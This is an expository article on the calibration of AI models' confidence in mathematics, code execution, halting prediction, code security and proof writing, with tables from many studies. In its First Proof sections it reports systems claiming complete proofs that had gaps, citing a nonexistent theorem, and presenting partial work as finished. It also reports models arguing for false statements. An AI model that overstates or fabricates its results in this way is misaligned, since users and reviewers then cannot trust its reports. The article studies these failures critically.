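Memorisation can also hide overconfidence. A model that solves 60% of new problems but always states 90% confidence is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If it has memorised the answers to half of a benchmark, it scores 80% overall and appears overconfident by only 10 points.

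Memorisation could have affected the AIME results. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so its training data could have included the 2024 problems, but not those from the February 2025 competition. Zeng and colleagues combined the two years, so their figures cannot show whether R1 was better calibrated on the older problems. GSMHard changes the numbers in GSM8K problems, which makes memorised answers wrong. But the larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder, so the drop in accuracy from GSM8K does not measure memorisation.

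Mei and colleagues found that models were better calibrated on benchmarks from 2018 and 2020 than on three newer ones. The training data may include more of the older questions, or the older questions may be easier. These explanations are hard to separate because researchers tend to create a new, harder benchmark when models answer almost all of the old one correctly.

### When few errors remain

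A very accurate model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and this can happen without memorisation. Qwen3-8B got 97.2% right on SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic problems. Its answer tokens had an ECE of only 0.028, although the model was again almost certain of every answer, including the wrong ones.

ECE measures the difference between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, which is always small when both are near 1. A model that always gives 99.9% confidence and is right 97% of the time makes 30 times as many errors as its confidence implies, but its ECE is only 0.029. The Brier score has the same weakness. At 97.2% accuracy, a model that always gives 100% confidence scores 0.0280, and one that always gives 97.2% scores 0.0272. At Llama's 35% accuracy on GSMHard, the same two strategies, giving 100% or the actual accuracy,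 score 0.65 and 0.23.

Overconfidence is also harder to correct when errors are rare. Ma and colleagues found that 50 marked answers were often enough to fit their correction, and that fewer were needed on GSMHard than on the easier sets. A random sample of 50 answers would contain about 32 errors on average for Llama on GSMHard, but between one and two for Qwen3 on SVAMP, where about a quarter of samples would contain none.

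Harder questions produce more errors to measure, but they also make a model look more overconfident because of the hard-easy effect. A single calibration figure for "mathematics" therefore depends heavily on how difficult the problems are for that model.

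## Can models tell what a program will do, and how sure to be?

Researchers can control how hard a question about a program is, for example by making a loop run longer, and they can often get the right answer from a computer. To find out what a program outputs on a given input, we can run it, provided it finishes. It is harder to tell whether a program will ever finish, and no general procedure can do so for every program. Whether a program is correct depends on what its author wanted, and tests check it only on some inputs.

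### Predicting the output

Here is a short Python function based on an example in Meta's paper *CWM* (2025), with different variable names:

```
def f(x, n):
    total = x
    for i in range(n):
        total = total + i * total
    return total
```

To find `f(1, 3)`, we run the loop with `i` equal to 0, 1 and 2, adding `i * total` to `total` each time. Starting from 1, `total` stays at 1, then becomes 2, then 6, so the function returns 6. Each pass multiplies `total` by `i + 1`, so the function returns $x \times n!$, and anyone who notices this can skip the loop.

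Meta trained Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, partly on records that list a Python program's variables after each line it runs. In September 2025 Meta reported the model's results on CruxEval, a set of 800 functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. The model predicted 66.6% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly, 87.7% when it wrote out the variables line by line, and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language.

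Newer models can handle longer programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) built 400 test cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them contest solutions. Each case had one input that led to a short run and one that led to a longer run. For some questions, the models had to give the values of several variables during the longer run, either partway through a loop or just after it. They could not execute any code.

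| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

One of the programs reads a string of 0s and 1s and keeps a running total. It prints 9 for the string 00110, and 251,502 for "01" repeated 501 times. Following the longer run step by step takes 1,002 passes through the loop. A model with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each pass right would finish without a mistake only 37% of the time. But a model can get the answer without following the loop, because the $k$-th "01" adds $2k$ to the total, which makes the sum $501 \times 502$.

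A good probability for a predicted output therefore depends on both the number of steps and whether the model has found a shortcut. This may be one reason run length alone predicted errors poorly. Among Python programs with similar memory use, doubling the number of steps raised the odds of an error by about 5%, and the data were also consistent with no increase.

Researchers have hardly measured calibration on this task. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* collected one answer per question and no confidence estimates. If GPT-5.6 Sol is calibrated, its average confidence should fall from 93% on the short runs to 77% on the long ones, but we don't know whether it does. This would be easy to test, since anyone can write new programs that no model has memorised and run them to get the answers.

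### Will the program halt?

If a program halts, we can find out by running it for long enough. But if it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether a program will halt. His proof, like the earlier argument that no program can be fully coherent, uses a program that does the opposite of whatever another program predicts it will do.

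A method can still settle many cases and abstain on the rest. For example, a program might start with any whole number $x$ and keep adding 2 while $x$ is even. If $x$ is odd, the program halts at once. If $x$ is even, $x$ stays even after each addition, so the program never halts. Software verification tools search for proofs of this kind, and the annual International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) compares these tools.

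Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave five language models the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of the 2025 competition. A program counts as halting only if it halts on every input, and 65.6% of the programs do. The models could answer "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". To support "does not halt", a model had to describe a path that the program could follow forever, as a graph of program states containing a cycle. The verification tool UAutomizer then checked this proof.

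The study used the competition's scoring:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "halts" | +2 |
| Correct "does not halt", valid proof | +1 |
| Correct "does not halt", invalid proof | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not halt" | −16 |
| Wrong "halts" | −32 |

The heaviest penalty is for wrongly answering "halts", because that mistake could let a program that freezes into use.

### How sure does a model need to be?

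Let $h$ be the probability that a program halts on every input. Answering "halts" earns 2 points with probability $h$ and loses 32 otherwise, so it beats abstaining only if

$$2h - 32(1-h) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad h > \frac{32}{34} \approx 94.1\%.$$

For "does not halt", we also need the probability $v$ that the proof will pass if the verdict is right. Let $q = 1-h$ be the probability that the program fails to halt on some input. Answering pays only if

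$$qv - 16(1-q) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > \frac{16}{16+v}.$$

If the proof is certain to pass, the threshold is again 94.1%. If the model has no chance of producing a valid proof, it can only lose by answering, however sure it is of the verdict.

Sultan and colleagues found that only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "does not halt" verdicts and 40.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's came with a valid proof. With $v = 0.41$, the threshold rises to 97.5%, and even a verdict that is certain to be correct earns only 0.41 points on average. Most failed proofs had the right format but described a path that the checker rejected. The competition accepts a proof if any one of several checkers accepts it, so the true rates may be higher.

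The chance of a valid proof also depends on the program. On 40 short programs that do not always halt, Claude's proofs passed about 80% of the time, which lowers the threshold to 95.2%. A model that could run the checker before answering could submit only proofs that passed, and would risk nothing if the checker was reliable.

Code World Model and Qwen3-32B both reached 94% accuracy in Meta's test on 230 Python programs, half of which always halted. Under the competition's scoring, answering with roughly that accuracy has the same expected score as abstaining. According to the instructions given to the models, wrong answers lose points, a wrong "halts" loses the most, and a model should abstain if unsure. The instructions did not include the point values, so the models could not calculate how confident they needed to be to answer.

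### What abstention is worth

The models rarely abstained. GPT-5 answered "unknown" in 0.5% of runs, Claude in 0.3% and Qwen3-32B in 2%. Sultan and colleagues therefore also used agreement among runs to decide when to abstain. They ran each model 20 times on every program and drew ten of the verdicts at random. If every "halts" or "does not halt" verdict among the ten was the same, they accepted it. If the ten included both, they counted the result as "unknown".

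| Model | Score, single run | Score, ten votes | "Unknown", single run | "Unknown", ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| Code World Model | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

PROTON, the tool that won the competition, scored 3,685 out of a possible 4,079 points, and UAutomizer came second with 3,334. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude would have placed second and third. This comparison doesn't account for computing resources. The tools ran on ordinary processors with a 15-minute limit per program, while each model needed ten runs. Both models have since been superseded, so these scores don't show what the best models can do now.

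Qwen3-32B shows how much abstention can be worth. Voting raised its average from about 0.1 points per program to 1.2, out of a possible 1.75. (These averages give each of the competition's four groups of programs equal weight.) To see where such a gain comes from, take a halting program on which eight runs in ten correctly say "halts" and the other two say "does not halt". A single run scores on average

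$$0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 16 = -1.6.$$

If the program does not halt, and eight runs in ten correctly say so, the average is much worse. About a quarter of Qwen's correct verdicts of this kind had valid proofs, so a single run would score

$$0.8 \times 0.25 - 0.2 \times 32 = -6.2.$$

Abstaining scores 0 in both cases, even though the model is usually right. If each run independently gives the majority verdict with probability 0.8, all ten agree only about 11% of the time, so the voting rule abstains on most such programs.

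The benefit of voting depends on the scoring. F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, here counts every "unknown" as a mistake. Voting lowered Qwen's F1 from 0.90 to 0.83 for halting programs and from 0.78 to 0.59 for the others.

Sultan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's small gain from voting implies better calibration. The small gain shows that GPT-5's verdicts were consistent, but the study did not measure calibration, because the models never stated probabilities. A model that gives the same wrong verdict ten times also gains nothing from voting.

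GPT-5's error rate varied with the type of program. It was about 15% on programs with several threads, which run parts of their code at the same time, but close to zero on programs with simple loops. Most of the errors on multi-threaded programs came from wrongly answering "does not halt". With a penalty of 16 points per error, errors on 15% of programs would lose more points than correct verdicts on the other 85% could gain. GPT-5's high overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it should answer on a multi-threaded program.

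### Confidence in code that a model has written

Researchers usually count generated code as correct if it passes tests the model has not seen. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) was an early study of whether models' confidence matches this outcome. It also examined a common correction called Platt scaling, which uses answers marked correct or incorrect to fit two numbers $a$ and $b$, and replaces each confidence score $u$ with $\sigma(au+b)$.

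If the original score says little about correctness, Platt scaling gives almost every answer the same probability, equal to the average success rate. The ECE is then close to zero, as it was for the forecaster who always said 0.5. The study calls this "bucket collapse" and recommends also reporting a skill score. If a share $q$ of the answers are correct,

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{q(1-q)}.$$

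A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than always stating $q$. The ten invented forecasts in the first section had a Brier score of 0.196, compared with 0.25 for always stating 0.5, so their skill was 0.22.

A programmer can't tell from a single probability for a long program where to look for a mistake. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tried to give each line a probability of being right. They had GPT-4o write programs for 1,775 problems, and 46% passed all the tests. For the failures, they asked stronger models to find the smallest change that would make the program pass, and counted the changed lines as wrong. In one program that shifts the digits of a number, only a ">=" sign needed changing.

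| Method | Skill | ECE | AUROC | Skill after scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Agreement among samples | −0.13 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Stated confidence | −0.18 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Trained classifier, small model | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Trained classifier, larger model | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

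After scaling, the token probabilities had the lowest ECE in the table but almost no skill, an example of bucket collapse. The classifiers did best. GPT-4o's activations are not public, so Gros and Devanbu gave the classifiers the activations of another model as it read GPT-4o's code. Activations from a model with 0.5 billion parameters worked nearly as well as those from one with 7 billion.

The classifiers were much weaker on unfamiliar kinds of problem. When Gros and Devanbu left functions from real GitHub projects out of the training data, the small model's skill on them was only 0.06. On another left-out set, it was −0.47. Some of the skill in the table may come from recognising which set a problem belongs to, because GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in one set and 24% in another.

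Looking at small pieces of code also helps to tell whether a model has revised code correctly. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that low token probabilities cluster around a few tokens. Confidence scores that accounted for this separated correct revisions from incorrect ones much better than scores for the whole text.

### Is the code secure?

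Code can pass every ordinary test and still be vulnerable to attack. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write 36,000 pieces of Python code for 100 security-related tasks. They counted code as secure if it worked and resisted a set of test attacks. The table compares each model's stated confidence with a constant forecast equal to that model's average success rate. "False trust" is the share of all the code that was not secure even though the model stated at least 80% confidence.

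| Model | Secure | ECE | Brier | Brier, always stating the average | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 38% |

All three models did far worse than the constant forecast. But part of their apparent overconfidence comes from a mismatch between the question and the scoring. The researchers asked for the probability that the code was secure *assuming that it worked*, but counted code that didn't work as insecure, so a model could answer perfectly and still appear overconfident. Calibration improved when they scored only code that worked.

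Confidence that the code worked was even less well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.43 for Gemini and 0.77 for Qwen. Siddiq and colleagues take this to suggest that models judge security more reliably than whether code works. A simpler explanation is that the models stated lower confidence in security, which was closer to the low success rates. Under the study's definition, secure code must also work, so the success rate for security can't be higher than the rate for working code. Lower confidence could therefore reduce the error even if the models couldn't tell secure code from insecure code.

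The study also reports an ECE near zero for a method that takes 20 samples per task and gives each sample a confidence equal to the share that passed the security tests. The method is therefore calibrated by construction. Unlike ordinary sampling agreement, it needs the test results that a forecast is supposed to predict.

Calibration was much worse when the models had to repair known security flaws in real projects with many files. ECE rose to 0.70–0.73, and false trust rose to 70–83%. These tasks also involved other programming languages and a different kind of work, so project size may not explain the whole change.

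Recalibration could correct much of this overconfidence, but it would not necessarily show which code to check. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) studied seven models trained to find defects and security flaws in existing code. For one of them, CodeBERT, a correction reduced the ECE of a confidence score from 0.129 to 0.022. They also measured the average accuracy of the remaining answers as they discarded more and more of the least certain ones, and the correction left this average at about 0.75. A correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot change which answers are the least certain. It can therefore help a model decide whether a verdict clears a fixed threshold, such as the 94% for "halts", but it cannot help decide which tenth of the code a programmer should review first.

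## Does a model know whether its own proof is correct?

We can't run a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose to look for mistakes, as we can with a program. We also can't grade it by its conclusion, as we would a numerical answer, because the problem usually states the conclusion. A bad argument can also reach a true conclusion. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct value, 1/4, but the same method turns 13/32 into 1/2, which is wrong.

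A proof is correct only if every step is. Suppose that a proof has 50 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right. The answer probability for the whole proof is then

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605.$$

To be 95% sure of the proof, we would have to be about 99.9% sure of each step.

The steps of a real proof are unlikely to be independent. In a 50-step proof where each step is 99% likely to be correct, the probability that the whole proof is correct can be anywhere from 50% to 99%, depending on how the errors are related. If the only possible error is a misread definition that would spoil every step at once, the whole proof is also 99% likely to be correct. If no two errors can occur together, the chance of an error somewhere is 50 × 1%, so the proof is only 50% likely to be correct.

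Some steps are also much riskier than others. If a proof has 49 routine steps at 99.9% confidence and one difficult step at 60%, the average confidence is about 99%, but the whole proof has only a 57% chance of being right. A model that checks its own work may miss an error in the difficult step for the same reason it made the error.

### A self-check on 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave the 700 problems then marked as open to Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia includes a verifier that checks whether its proofs, written in ordinary language, might be correct. Human mathematicians then graded the responses that passed.

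| Stage | Responses remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Passed by Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Kept after a quick check by mathematicians | 27 |
| Correct and relevant, according to experts | 13 |

The graders found 12 of the 212 responses ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those 63 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Of the remaining 13, eight repeated or pointed to solutions already in the literature. The other five were apparently new, though three of them were only partial solutions.

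The verifier gave verdicts without probabilities. If we read a pass as "more likely right than wrong", it was overconfident, since only 31.5% of the gradable responses were even technically correct. Yet it may have been a fairly good checker. Suppose that Aletheia had produced 70 correct proofs and 630 wrong ones, and that the verifier passed 90% of the correct proofs and 22% of the wrong ones. It would then have passed 63 correct proofs and about 139 wrong ones, close to the actual result. If 630 of the proofs had been correct and 70 wrong, about 97% of those the same verifier passed would have been correct. As with the Miller–Rabin test, the probability that a candidate that passes is good depends on the share of good candidates among those tested. We can't calculate the verifier's real error rates, because the study gives no grades for the responses it did not pass.

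Checking the steps would not have revealed the 50 misreadings. Most arose because Aletheia did not have the definitions used on Bloom's site. "Convolution", for example, has two standard meanings in number theory. In other cases the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition. For problem 75, the site had accurately copied a flawed statement from one of Erdős's papers, and Aletheia correctly solved the non-trivial question as it was worded. Feng and colleagues found that establishing what a problem meant, and whether someone had already solved it, took longer than checking the proofs.

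### Confident failures in First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests based on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so no model can have memorised the solutions. For the first round, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research (*First Proof*, 2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. The Sociable reports that, in the team's own trials, models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently wrote proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct.

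Experts could also be too confident in these proofs. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems. OpenAI's researchers at first thought the proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed their minds after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. They still thought at least five of the other proofs were likely to be right. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the solutions submitted in this round nearly impossible to check.

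The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four systems on ten new problems and received 39 submissions. At least two referees read each one without knowing which system had written it. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The editors passed 17 and failed 22. Their summaries describe a clear admission of incompleteness in only four of the failures. In a fifth, the system stated that its solution was partial but then wrote most of the text as if it were complete.

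No system came close to a proof on problem 4, which was in geometry. ProofCouncil, which mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, proved part of the result and made clear that the rest was missing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used on its own, quoted a theorem nearly identical to the problem and deduced the answer from it. It attributed the theorem to a real paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such result.

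On Problem 5, ChatGPT claimed a complete proof but misquoted a known result at the step it had described as the key point. The result holds almost everywhere, but the proof needed it to hold everywhere. The referees thought that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), also based on GPT-5.5 Pro, failed on the same problem but acknowledged the gap.

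The instructions may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's prompt told ChatGPT to "not return until a complete proof is achieved", and the summaries mention no admission in any of its five failures. A model that gives a confident wrong proof may therefore be able to detect the problem but still present the proof as complete because it was told to finish.

The referees often found routine steps worked out in great detail, while the hardest step got only a phrase such as "standard arguments" or an irrelevant citation. In the earlier calculation with one weak step, adding detail to the other 49 steps could raise the probability that the answer is correct from 57% to at most 60%.

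In October 2026, First Proof (2026) ran a third round in which a wrong proof could score below zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a blank submission or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness. If a correct proof earned one point and a wrong one lost one, a system should submit a proof whenever it estimated more than a 50% chance that the proof was correct.

ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted nothing on some problems, so it scored zero for correctness on those instead of risking a penalty. An entry built on Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, made major errors in every proof it submitted, so it would have scored higher on correctness if it had submitted nothing.

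### Models as graders

Expert referees are scarce, so researchers increasingly ask language models to grade proofs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with human experts as graders of more than 1,300 proofs. Five models wrote the proofs for 272 problems at late undergraduate or early graduate level. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

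| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Share correct among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 73% |

The last column follows from the others if we take the experts' grades as correct. A proof from this collection has a 68% chance of being right before any model grades it. A pass from GPT-5.2 Pro raises that chance to 83%, while a pass from Llama raises it only to 73%.

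Gonzalez and colleagues found that models scored proofs from their own model family at most 0.033 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for proof quality and each grader's general strictness. Their leniency varied more by subject. Several models were too generous in combinatorics, but some were harsher than the experts in complex analysis, where human graders accept certain standard steps without explanation. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro stricter instructions hardly changed its agreement with the experts.

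Other studies report much closer agreement, partly because they compare averages. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested an automatic grader on olympiad-style proofs from 14 models. The average grade it gave each model had a correlation of 0.96 with the human average on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But a grader can rank models perfectly and still be unreliable on single proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 91% of correct proofs and 38% of flawed ones. If those rates were the same for every model, and a share $q$ of a model's proofs were correct, the share passed would be

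$$0.91q + 0.38(1-q) = 0.38 + 0.53q.$$

This is a straight line, so the correlation across models would be 1 even though the grader accepts more than a third of the flawed proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* recommends that humans check individual grades.

A grader can also reject an incorrect proof for the wrong reason, and a score based only on verdicts would count that rejection as correct. Aletheia's first proof for problem 7 in the first round of First Proof contained a well-hidden fatal error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had difficulty locating this error and was prone to object instead to an assumption that specialists in the field make by convention.

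Some of a model's apparent errors as a grader may be errors in the human grades. When mathematicians regraded solutions for *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, they gave the same mark as the original graders on a four-point scale in 56% of cases and were within one point in 90%. The two sets of graders agreed 94% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 67% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. The second graders knew less about the topics than the original ones, so these figures probably understate how well experts agree.

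*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring several graders to pass a proof unanimously let through fewer flawed proofs than a majority vote did, but rejected more correct ones. The best cheap open models agreed with human pass-or-fail grades as well as the leading models did, at 1–10% of the cost.

Success counts are hard to interpret when a model's verdict is the only evidence. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts all ten second-round First Proof problems as passes for its system, Ansatz, including the geometry problem that no system had solved in June. A separate copy of the model had accepted nine full proofs, and the tenth pass was for a partial result. The paper notes that acceptance by a model differs from validation by experts.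 The count may be right, but by itself it is the same kind of evidence as the 212 passes from Aletheia's verifier.

### "Proving" false statements

Researchers can avoid grading proofs by asking for a proof of something false, since any claimed proof must then be wrong. *BrokenMath* (2025) altered true theorems to make plausible false ones. Models often accepted the false statement and wrote a convincing argument for it, especially when the original problem was hard for them. Several remedies made this less common, but none eliminated it.

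The best models have since improved a great deal. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) maintain a similar test called BrokenArXiv. Since August 2026, they have drawn its false statements from conjectures and predictions that new papers refute. In one question, the model must try to prove that a certain kind of finite group exists in which two randomly chosen elements commute with probability 1/17. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement in the August set. On a companion set of short-answer questions, it presented all its wrong answers as guesses. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model they tested, still sometimes claimed to have proved false statements.

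This is the best evidence so far that a model can recognise when it does not have a proof. But it covers only attempts to prove false statements, which a model can reject by finding a counterexample. When the statement is true but the proof is flawed, there is no counterexample to find. Most of the failed proofs in First Proof were for true statements.

### What a check in Lean settles

Checking a formal proof in Lean removes nearly all doubt about its steps. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, describes a strict version of this check. The grading program rejects any proof that leaves a gap or adds an axiom. It then runs the proof through Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies each inference, and compares the theorem with a reference statement. A second checker independently repeats the work, and both must accept the proof. The probability that a formal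 proof is correct after passing these checks is close to 1, whether it has 50 steps or 50,000.

In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had one copy of GPT-5 write proofs and another criticise them, then had the accepted proofs translated into Lean for a formal check. They point out that the Lean version can be valid even if the prose contains a mistake. A person must also confirm that the formal premises and conclusion match the original theorem. This work took longer than they expected, and in November 2025 they warned that readers should not yet take any of their proofs as correct.

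Mismatches between a formal statement and its intended meaning are easy to overlook because formal languages have unfamiliar conventions. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The formula $n - 1 + 1 = n$ is therefore false when $n$ is 0, even though it looks obvious. Khaitan and colleagues had to discard two solutions because the formal statements differed from what the researchers had meant.

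We can separate the two sources of doubt:

$$P(\text{problem solved}) = P(\text{proof valid}) \times P(\text{statement as intended} \mid \text{proof valid}).$$

For Aletheia's 200 responses, this is 63/200 × 13/63 = 13/200. Lean can raise the first factor to almost 1, but it does not raise the second, which was only 21%.

The second factor can be low even if most statements are right, because a badly stated problem is often easier. Suppose 5% of the statements in a collection misstate the intended problem, and a model can prove 80% of those but only 2% of the rest. In a collection of 1,000, it would prove 40 wrong statements and 19 right ones, so about two thirds of its valid proofs would be for wrong statements. So if a model proves a famous open problem, there is reason to reread the statement, especially if the proof is short.

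Even so, formal checking saves a lot of work. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) describes an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems with proofs in Lean, so nobody had to sort through flawed proofs as Aletheia's graders did. Someone still has to check the statements, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

This checking can fall behind when many proofs arrive at once. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

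## How good are models' probabilities for open conjectures?

Someone deciding which problem to work on needs a probability before the model has written a proof to check. An open conjecture has no known answer, so the only way to score the forecast is to record it, attempt the problem and compare the forecast with the result.

Khaitan and colleagues did this with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study shapes such as soap films. The researchers had asked for 50 obscure conjectures and 50 fairly well-known ones, and only ones that the model gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two working sessions. One conjecture is that the regular pentagon has the lowest note of all pentagonal drums with the same area. The model put its chance of settling this at 85%.

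Until September 1, the same family of models worked on all 100 conjectures with web search, computation and parallel copies that reviewed one another's arguments. A proof or a counterexample counted as a solution. Lean checked every solution, though some of the formal proofs assume known geometric facts.

Khaitan and colleagues then excluded 13 conjectures. Eight had already been solved when the model gave its probabilities. The model had solved two while compiling the list, and other people had published solutions to six, five of which were wrongly listed as open. The other five excluded conjectures had faulty statements, including the two that the model "solved" by exploiting a missing condition. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 conjectures. Other researchers solved three more after the forecasts, and these count as failures for the model.

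| Stated probability of success | Conjectures | Mean stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 |
| All | 87 | 0.617 | 9 | 0.103 |

The model's probabilities implied about 54 solutions. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. A forecaster who always stated the true success rate would have scored

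$$0.103 \times 0.897 \approx 0.093.$$

Nobody knew that rate in advance, but a rough guess of 20% for every conjecture would have scored 0.10.

The model's probabilities ranked the conjectures with an AUROC of 0.714, which was better than they matched how often it solved them. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. However, the nine solutions are not independent, because two share one argument and three share another. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole groups of related problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

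A much simpler rule would have ranked the conjectures about as well. Eight of the nine solutions were to obscure conjectures. Before the faulty statements are removed, each half of the list has 46 conjectures that were open at the time of the forecast. Putting every obscure conjecture ahead of every well-known one gives an AUROC of

$$\frac{8 \times 45 + \tfrac12(8 \times 38 + 1 \times 45)}{9 \times 83} \approx 0.716,$$

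compared with 0.718 for the model's probabilities on the same 92. The probabilities may still contain something more, because they had an AUROC of 0.73 within the obscure half alone. But that figure rests on eight solutions.

Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often treated a promising reduction as a proof. Its only 90% forecast in the main set was for a conjecture about a surface whose instability it tried to calculate exactly. It reduced the problem to inequalities but could not prove them. On another conjecture, which it had rated at 85%, it showed only that the answer depends on the signs of two expressions.

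### What the study leaves open

The model listed only conjectures that it rated at 50% or more, so we can't tell whether it recognises hopeless problems. With that minimum, even a forecaster who knew the results could not have achieved a Brier score better than 0.224, by giving 100% to the nine solved conjectures and 50% to the rest.

Asking for a hundred such conjectures may have pushed the forecasts up. If the model could find only 60 that met the standard, it would have to overstate its chances on the other 40 to complete the list. Of the 100 forecasts, 23 were exactly 50%, the lowest the rule allowed.

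Because of this selection, we also can't conclude that the model overrates itself on a typical conjecture. Suppose it considers 1,000 conjectures and can solve 10% of them. It gives 60% to 100 of them and 4.4% to the other 900, but its forecasts are unrelated to which ones it can solve, so it solves 10% of each group. Its average forecast over all 1,000 is 10%, which is correct, but it is overconfident by 50 percentage points on the forecasts above 50%. The study does show that the high forecasts were miscalibrated, since a calibrated forecaster would be right on average about the forecasts above any threshold.

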